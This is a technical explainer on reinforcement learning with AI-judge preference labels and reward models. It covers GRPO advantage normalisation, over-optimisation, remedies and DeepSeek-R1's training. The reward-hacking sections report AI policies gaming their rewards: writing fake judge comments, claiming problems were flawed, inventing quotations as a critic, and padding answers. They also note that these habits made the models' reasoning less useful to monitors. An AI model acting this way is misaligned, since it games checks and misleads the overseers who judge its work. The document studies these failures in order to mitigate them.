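Dividing by the spread made almost no difference on mathematics. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 23.4 per cent with the division and 23.5 per cent without. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4 per cent either way.

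They attribute this to the absence of noise in the rewards. Another reason may be that the spread of such rewards can't vary much. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the spread lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change one prompt's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.5. For the notes and cards, that factor was 100. The maths runs also had no KL penalty for the division to weaken.

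### Fewer distinct answers

GRPO improved the answers but made them much more alike. NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that call for varied responses, and it uses a trained classifier to count how many of a model's answers to one prompt differ in meaning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average count fell from 5.28 to 2.08. A 70-billion-parameter Llama started lower, at 2.95, and fell to 2.31.

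Counting distinct phrases would have missed most of this loss, because the smaller model was repeating its ideas in different words. Its rate of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent.

Removing the division recovered only 0.20 of the 3.20 distinct answers that the smaller model had lost, so most of the loss must have other causes. The formulas in the previous section suggest that one cause is training with a small KL penalty, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. The loss of variety can make the noise problem worse. As the answers in a group become more alike, their true qualities tend to converge, and errors make up more of the remaining spread.

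Li and colleagues' method, Darling, rewards variety directly. A classifier sorts a group's answers by meaning, and each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun, each gets 2/3, and the other two get 1. The training reward is the quality score multiplied by the normalised diversity. Without division by the spread, Darling produced 5.49 distinct answers and won 55.2 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 3.35 and 51.6 per cent with the division.

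Multiplying quality by diversity is awkward with a Bradley-Terry model because its scores have no fixed zero. An answer with a score of −2 and a diversity of 0.5 gets a reward of −1, so repetition would raise its reward. Putting quality and diversity on a standard scale and then adding them avoids this. In the same study, adding did almost as well as multiplying, with 5.23 distinct answers and a win rate of 53.2 per cent.

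A measure of diversity that takes less compute is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. Rewarding this share without dividing by the group's spread gave 3.59 distinct answers. On maths problems, however, the policy learned to increase its diversity reward by adding irrelevant reflections after its solution, such as comments on how hard the problem had been.

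### The same problem in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in training FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. The policy produced eight images per prompt, and a reward model scored each one. Images for the same prompt often received nearly identical scores, and dividing by their spread turned the small differences into large advantages. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage".

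With the HPSv2 reward model, scores kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, leaving the colours heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images degraded more slowly, becoming unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups, which fits the explanation, but the two reward models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

Pref-GRPO addresses this by replacing scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. On the paper's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts, Pref-GRPO scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores and 61.3 for the model before reinforcement learning.

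Wang and colleagues attribute part of Pref-GRPO's improvement to the wider spread of win rates, which range from 0 to 1. The wider spread alone can't explain that part, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's spread.

Win rates also don't reflect how close each comparison was. If the reward model's scores decide each comparison, and a tie counts as a win for neither side, the notes and the cards both get win rates of 1, 2/3, 0 and 0. After the division, the advantages are 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96 in both groups. Using win rates does change the relative distances between answers, so an answer with an extreme score can no longer shift the mean so far that the second-best answer gets no credit.

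To separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a better judge, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates and trained on those. The drift towards dark images largely stopped, but the benchmark result rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of Pref-GRPO's gain on that benchmark therefore came from the model that compared images directly. When two images are close in quality, comparing them directly seems to work better than subtracting their separate scores.

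Pairwise comparison takes longer as groups grow, because a group of eight contains 28 pairs and a group of 16 contains 120. In the paper's timing test, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with eight images, and 22 instead of 5 with 16. The method tolerated random errors fairly well, with the benchmark result falling from 69.5 to 67.9 when the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the comparisons. The flips were independent, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the comparisons shared a bias.

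### Ways to limit the effect

Applied to the two worked groups, the possible remedies give the best answers very different advantages.

| Method | Best note | Best card |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| No division | 2 | 0.02 |
| Division by the spread of the whole batch | 2.31 | 0.023 |
| Win rates from the scores, then standard GRPO | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Dropping groups with a spread below 0.1 | 1.63 | No update |

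Leaving out the division is the simplest change and has the most direct evidence for it. It keeps the hundredfold difference between the two groups, but the developer then has to choose $\beta$ to suit the scale of the reward model's scores.

Dividing by one number for the whole batch avoids that. GRPO still subtracts each group's own mean, then divides all the differences by their standard deviation across the batch, which is 0.87 for these two groups. Doubling every score doesn't change the advantages, and the notes still count for a hundred times as much as the cards. But an answer's advantage now depends on which other prompts are in the batch, and a single prompt with extreme scores can shrink the advantages for all the others.

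Dropping prompts with a small spread removes the worst cases, but the right threshold depends on the reward model. A small spread may mean that the policy's answers are equally good, or that the reward model can't distinguish them. Dropping prompts also wastes the answers already generated. Adding a constant to the spread before dividing is less wasteful. With a constant of 0.1, the best note's advantage is 1.51 and the best card's is 0.18. Developers can also give less weight to uncertain reward scores.

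### When small differences deserve large updates

Li and colleagues point out that the division can help when the scores are reliable, meaning that $\tau^2$ is small compared with $V$. A small gap between scores then reflects a real difference in quality, and magnifying it lets the policy learn from it.

Suppose the rewards are exact and one of eight solutions to a hard problem is correct. That solution's advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. On an easier problem, where half the solutions are correct, each correct one gets 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. The division raises the weight of the rare success from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of a common one. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the variant Dr. GRPO in 2025, criticised this extra weight on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on how much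 the policy can learn from such prompts, and the maths results above suggest that it makes little difference to accuracy.

Without the division, an accurate reward model can teach very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this for the usual RLHF objective with undivided scores. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, shifting probability between those answers barely changes the expected score, so the gradient is close to zero. The time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

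$$\left(\text{average variance of the scores}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is over the starting policy's answers. If every prompt resembled the cards instead of the notes, the variance would be 10,000 times smaller and this minimum time would be about 22 times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

Like this pipeline, the accompanying experiments used AI labels and Bradley-Terry reward models. Razin and colleagues treated scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth and used them to label preference pairs. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of pairs and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread. They also made a sixth reward model by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but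 its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the fitted models on the same overall scale.

The policy trained on the perfectly accurate scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate scores. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true score correlated at 0.83 with the reward model's variance and at −0.51 with its accuracy on answers from other models. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of an accurate reward model with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

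High reward variance made training faster but did not always improve true quality. In the first few passes, training on some fitted reward models worked better than training on the true scores. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the fitted models and could fall. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality, because its accuracy was low.

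GRPO's division by the spread makes every group's advantages equally large, which could help with slow learning, but it also magnifies noise in groups with a small spread. It magnifies both the reward model's errors and the sampling noise in a gradient estimated from a few answers, which would be there even if every score were correct. Razin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying all the scores, because that also multiplies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the scores didn't change the pattern of results.

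A better solution is a reward model that can distinguish the policy's answers, so that its scores differ more. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training the reward model on pairs written by the policy, instead of pairs from an existing dataset, doubled the variance from 0.314 to 0.630. It also raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers from 76.2 to 63.0 per cent. Using the policy's answers for three-quarters of the prompts kept most of the benefits, with a variance of 0.616 and an accuracy of 65.6 per cent on the policy's answers and 73.2 per cent on the dataset's. These results support having the judge label pairs written by the supervised fine-tuned model, as in Constitutional AI.

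### The division by length

Standard GRPO also divides by each answer's length, so it discourages each token less in a long, poor answer than in a short, poor one. Among good answers, it reinforces each token more in the shorter ones. This could make a policy's poor answers grow longer while its good ones stay short.

Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the spread. Li and colleagues, who cite the same bias towards long answers, instead divide the sum over all tokens in a group by the group's total length. Every token in the group then has equal weight, so a poor 200-token note gets four times the total push of an equally poor 50-token note, if each token's gradient is about the same size. They used this averaging in both arms of their test on chat prompts, so the length correction can't explain the gain from removing the division by the spread.

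If a learned reward model overrates long answers, those answers will tend to have positive advantages, and dividing by length weakens the updates that make them more likely. Removing that division to correct GRPO's length bias would then let the policy learn the reward model's bias towards length faster. A developer who plans to remove it has more reason to check the judge's labels and the reward model for length bias first.

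## Reward hacking during training and what limits it

A reward model can do well on its test pairs and still reward the policy for bad answers, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers the reward model scores.

### How the policy finds the reward model's mistakes

Each GRPO update makes high-scoring answers more common, including answers that the reward model scores too highly. The policy therefore drifts towards text that was rare or absent in the reward model's training pairs, where scoring mistakes are more likely and no label corrects them.

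Suppose the starting policy opens one note in 50 with "Warmest greetings", and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of such notes. A group of 16 notes has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one with this opening. If the notes are otherwise equally good and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a single note with this opening gets an advantage of 0.47 and the other 15 get −0.03 each. The opening becomes more common, so more groups contain it. When half the notes in a group have it, they each get an advantage of 0.25 and the rest get −0.25. Once every note opens this way, the bonus raises every score and the group's mean by 0.5, so it cancels out. The bonus then no longer reinforces the opening, but only the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards its earlier openings.

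Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the effect of noise in the score from a breakdown in the relationship between score and true quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, a high score partly reflects luck. When quality and noise are normally distributed and the noise has one third the variance of quality, true quality still rises with the score, but on average only three quarters as fast.

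Quality can fall when a feature that went with better answers in the training data stops doing so. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the policy may learn to write answers much longer than any in those pairs, at lengths where more text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect such failures outside the training data to cause most of the decline in true quality.

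### A law for the rise and fall

Measuring this decline with human labels would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one this model scored higher as the preferred answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

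The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks when $\ln d = a/b - 1$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, it peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20, and is back at its starting value of zero when the divergence reaches 148.

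Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

Like the pipeline, these experiments used a learned reward model and labels from an AI model, but they used PPO instead of GRPO. They treated the labeller's own score as the truth, so they measure only how far the reward model departs from its labeller. In the pipeline, the judge's mistakes add to that error. If the judge prefers long notes, longer notes would count as an improvement in this kind of experiment.

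Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same law fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with quality judged by GPT-4. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating training as a selection problem. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A KL divergence of $K$ allows a choice among about $e^K$ answers, while $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers. The smaller of these two numbers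 limits the gain in true score:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of $K = \ln(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million adds only 2.3 to this limit and, with $p = 1$, about 10 per cent to the attainable gain.

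To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and fitted Bradley-Terry models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest of these models, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best attainable true score, $\ln M$ itself explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 per cent. The relationship also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

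These tests used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach a similar gain, so a developer can't directly use $\ln(pM)$ as the stopping point for a GRPO run.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking in October 2026 when they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on two open-ended tasks. In clinical counselling, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences.

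Both reward models were Bradley-Terry models, so the experiment differs from this pipeline mainly in using human labels. Training ran for 200 steps using a variant of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per group. This variant did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the noise that this division amplifies can't explain the results.

Two outside benchmarks tracked quality during training. MindEval rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The AI model GLM 5.2 scored both.

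| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, results on both benchmarks peaked and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

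A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, but the policy was using this opening everywhere. The reward model could not detect the repetition because it scored each reply without comparing it with replies to other patients. The benchmark score for natural, unformulaic language fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps, which accounts for half of the overall decline in the counselling result. Scores on the other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

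The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent. The final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning. This change could make the reasoning less useful to developers who read it to monitor a model.

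Longer conversations did not prevent the hacking. Baldo and colleagues repeated the counselling experiment with a simulated patient and up to four policy replies per conversation, so the reward model could take the policy's earlier replies into account. The benchmark result again rose, then fell, and several of the same habits appeared.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts penalties from the reward for behaviours that emerge during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and the signs of their advantages. It looks for flaws in the answers that training is reinforcing and describes one in words. A new penalty requires examples from at least two groups, and a further check rejects it if an existing penalty covers the same behaviour.

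A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list of active penalties. The reward becomes

$$r(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A reply that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties gets a reward of 0.4, less than a reply that scores 0.8 and triggers none. A penalty is dropped from the list once no sampled reply triggers it. The list is updated in parallel with training, so training doesn't have to pause for new penalties.

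The counselling run produced 20 penalties. They covered asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, and lecturing on psychology without being asked. The word "okay" spread as it had without penalties until a penalty covering it took effect at around step 47. Some habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common persisted at low rates.

At the end of training, replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone showed more than four of the 20 habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with penalties. The penalised policy scored lower on the reward model but did better on both benchmarks, and its final results beat the other policy's best checkpoints.

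GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which might have favoured Dynalize. But two other AI models that judged the same counselling sessions gave Dynalize leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. The comparison includes no human ratings. The method also needs a model that can tell bad habits from good ones, and it can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the answers.

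Baldo and colleagues tried to use a list of known flaws to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 extra pairs from answers generated during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and had a high score from the original reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

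The corrected reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61 per cent, almost the same as the original's 78.48. A policy trained against it also hacked it, mostly through habits that were not on the first list. Correcting the known mistakes left others for the policy to exploit, and test accuracy did not reveal them.

### A weaker judge and an opposing critic

Having a judge reward each answer directly doesn't prevent hacking either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the solution. Like this pipeline, the study used AI feedback, but it had no Bradley-Terry model and used Google's own reinforcement learning algorithm instead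 of GRPO. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write comments that looked like the judge's own, to use an authoritative tone and to claim that problems were flawed. About 90 per cent of solutions contained fake judge comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 per cent point. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

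Kenton and colleagues then gave the policy a second role as a critic. After writing a solution, the policy also wrote an argument against it, which the judge read before giving its verdict. If the solution earned a reward of 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level as training continued. Training the policy on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

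The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers couldn't have picked the best checkpoint from the first run. Training was slower, though, because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its arguments grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers contained this by limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words and penalising it for going over. They think a critic will probably exploit the judge by default without such restrictions. But a word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

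Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training that a solution was correct. Its usual prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only for defeating them. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting its replies to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic under the weakened judge restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

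The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This pipeline also uses pairwise comparisons, but it collects them before training, so the policy can't adapt to the judge directly. A Bradley-Terry model scores only the answer, so a critic's argument would not affect the score. The judge could read such arguments while labelling pairs, though Kenton and colleagues did not test this.

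The results may not extend to open-ended questions, where the judge can't work out a correct answer. They also depend on the set-up. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which a critic raised accuracy on easier maths problems but made reward hacking worse.

### Staying close and stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not change the true score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence, much like stopping sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

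A penalty can also be too weak to help. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to write summaries using Dr. GRPO, the variant without the two divisions. Even with a penalty weight of 0.01, the true score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. With a weight of 0.001, the score collapsed. A developer needs some measure of true quality to choose a suitable weight.

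Early stopping needs the same measure, because the reward model's score keeps rising even as results decline and so can't show when to stop. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, perfectly timed stopping would have preserved the best results of 3.69 and 58.9, but those were still below the final results with evolving penalties. With R1, DeepSeek took the cruder precaution of using preference rewards only in a short final part of training.

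The AI judge can compare a few hundred new pairs of answers from each checkpoint. If the reward model's preferences match the judge's less and less often, the policy has probably started to exploit the reward model. This check would miss any flaw that the judge also favors, so people still need to compare some of the answers.

### Fresh labels

Instead of stopping, developers can label pairs written by the latest policy, retrain the reward model and continue. The new pairs contain the very answers that the old reward model misjudged. Gao and colleagues' law gives an optimistic forecast. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the true score should be higher than after a single round by

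$$b\,d \ln k$$

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the peak of 1.79 to 4.28 at the same distance. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO and a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a larger reward model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions of the method gained little after the third round.

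Wolf and colleagues got much better results when they trained each new reward model on the preference pairs from all rounds so far rather than only the latest round. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early reward hacking.

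An AI judge can cheaply label new answers in every round, which people would otherwise have to do. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of 6 cents per label, labelling 1,000 new pairs costs $60. New labels from the same judge make the reward model match that judge more closely, but they don't correct the judge's biases. Wolf and colleagues couldn't detect this limit in their experiment because they treated the labeller's score as the truth.

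### Combining several reward models

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistake may earn little reward from a second model that doesn't make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in Gao and colleagues' set-up, which uses a large reward model in place of human raters. Combining several reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest of their scores, reduced over-optimisation.

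Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward hacking in *Helping or Herding?*, using human labels and PPO, with Bradley-Terry reward models for two of the three tasks. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs. On the summarization task, the 25 models of the largest size had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Disagreement between models increased as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

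Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models gave better policies than using one. Models with different pretraining worked better together than models that differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models is expensive. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, which matters when the ensemble uses the median or lowest score. The researchers therefore added a loss term that keeps the sum of each pair's scores near zero. Averaging the scores in GRPO wouldn't require this term because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

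The combined models still shared some mistakes. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and those trained on summary preferences became too wordy, because all the reward models favoured these features. If each model's error has a shared part with variance $c$ and an independent part with variance $v$, the variance of the average error over $n$ models is

$$c + \frac{v}{n}$$

With $c$ and $v$ both 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. As the number of reward models grows, the policy approaches the one that their average reward favours, so it keeps any bias the models share. In this pipeline, reward models trained on one judge's labels would all learn that judge's biases.

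Using several judges reduces reward hacking but may not prevent it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several AI models evaluated solutions to school maths problems directly. Their combined reward was smoother than a single model's, but with long training it still rose while accuracy fell, because the policy had found answers that all the models rated highly.

### Discounting doubtful scores

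*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a single reward model that also estimates how reliable each score is. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8.0, while a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords scores 20.0. The group's mean score is 9.0, so standard GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66.

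The proposed reward model predicts a range for each score. A wide range means that the score is uncertain, and the method converts its width into a noise variance. It then multiplies the answer's advantage by

$$\frac{\text{variance of true scores in the group}}{\text{variance of true scores in the group} + \text{noise variance of this score}}$$

If the noise variance is four times the variance of true scores, the factor is 0.2, which would shrink the padded answer's advantage. But the method still subtracts the ordinary mean of 9.0, so the good answer's advantage stays negative.

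The paper tests the reward model's predictions but reports no results from training a policy this way. On three datasets, the reward model made smaller errors than competing methods did when each was tested on the half of the answers it was most certain about. The reward model also learned from ratings of single answers instead of pairs. Calibrating the ranges requires a separate set of rated answers from the same source as the training data, so the ranges may become unreliable when developers would need them most, as the policy moves away from that data.

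Ono and colleagues look for doubtful scores in a different way, and they did train policies. They focus on the sign of the advantage, which decides whether an update makes an answer more or less probable. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign. That layer multiplies the answer's internal representation $h_i$ by a list of weights, so the smallest change has size

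$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage without division by the spread and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_i$. Suppose two answers both lie at a distance of 2 from the average representation, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. An advantage of 1 gives $\Delta = 0.5$, so the method keeps 60 per cent of it. An advantage of 0.2 gives $\Delta = 0.1$ and a factor of −1, so the update reverses direction.

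The experiments tested the method on summaries and general instructions. A larger reward model labelled the preference pairs for the two smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano labelled them for the two larger ones. Like this pipeline, the runs with the larger policies combine an AI judge, a Bradley-Terry model and a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often the labeller preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person.

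| Task and policy | Labeller | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | Reward model | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reward model | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reward model | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
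| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Dr. GRPO greatly improved most of the summaries but made the answers to general instructions worse, even as judged by the model that had labelled the pairs. The drop is clearer for the smaller policy, at 10.9 points, than for the larger one, where the drop of 5.6 points is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

SignCert-PO avoided both drops and added almost no training time. It helped most when the reward model was small or was trained on little data. With Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards chance (50 per cent) under Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60 per cent under SignCert-PO. An ensemble of three smaller reward models reached a win rate of only 6.1 per cent in that setting. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, however, an alternative that changes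 how the reward model is trained did better than SignCert-PO, with a win rate of 78.3 per cent.

The method still needs a KL penalty, and its true score collapsed along with Dr. GRPO's when the penalty weight was 0.001. It also can't detect a bias that the reward model has learned firmly. If the judge consistently preferred longer notes, small changes to the last layer would not flip the sign of a long note's advantage. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the labeller's win rate. A developer could use the judge for this too, but would then be choosing the settings that best match the judge's preferences, including its biases.

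## The whole pipeline in one published system: DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. It became known mainly for what it learned from verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming, but in the last part of its training DeepSeek also used preference pairs from an AI judge, a reward model fitted to those pairs, and GRPO. Few developers have described using all three together in a large model.

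Many of the details come from a longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published later in 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's team responded to peer reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data.

Newer models have since replaced R1. DeepSeek (2026) lists an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 that August, V3.2 in December, V4-Pro in August 2026 and V4.1-Flash that September. The reward method had changed by V3.2, for which DeepSeek used a judge with a rubric for each general prompt.

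### The training stages

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model, V3-Base, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions.

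DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning produced a model called Dev1.
2. GRPO with verifiable rewards, plus a bonus for reasoning in the right language, produced Dev2.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them from areas such as writing and translation, produced Dev3.
4. GRPO with verifiable rewards and, near the end, preference rewards produced R1.

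### From four verdicts to 66,000 pairs

The judge was DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same V3-Base. Its prompt followed the format of the ArenaHard benchmark's judge prompt. The judge had to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then considered whether the responses were helpful, relevant and concise, and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from one response being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better.

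DeepSeek had the judge score each pair four times, randomly assigning the responses to positions A and B each time, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1 and made sure winning and losing responses had similar lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs, all on questions that didn't call for step-by-step reasoning.

The filter was probably strict. If the five verdicts count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a response that the judge calls "slightly better" all four times averages exactly 1, and DeepSeek would discard the pair. A pair would need at least one verdict of "significantly better" to stay in the data. The reward model would therefore learn from pairs with a clear winner, not from the smaller differences that GRPO groups may contain.

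Random positions also give weaker protection against position bias than an equal number of calls in each order. If DeepSeek drew each position independently, about one pair in eight had the same order in all four calls. A judge that always strongly preferred the first response would give such a pair an average of 2, so the pair would pass the filter with a winner picked by chance. Over many pairs, these random labels add noise without favouring any kind of answer.

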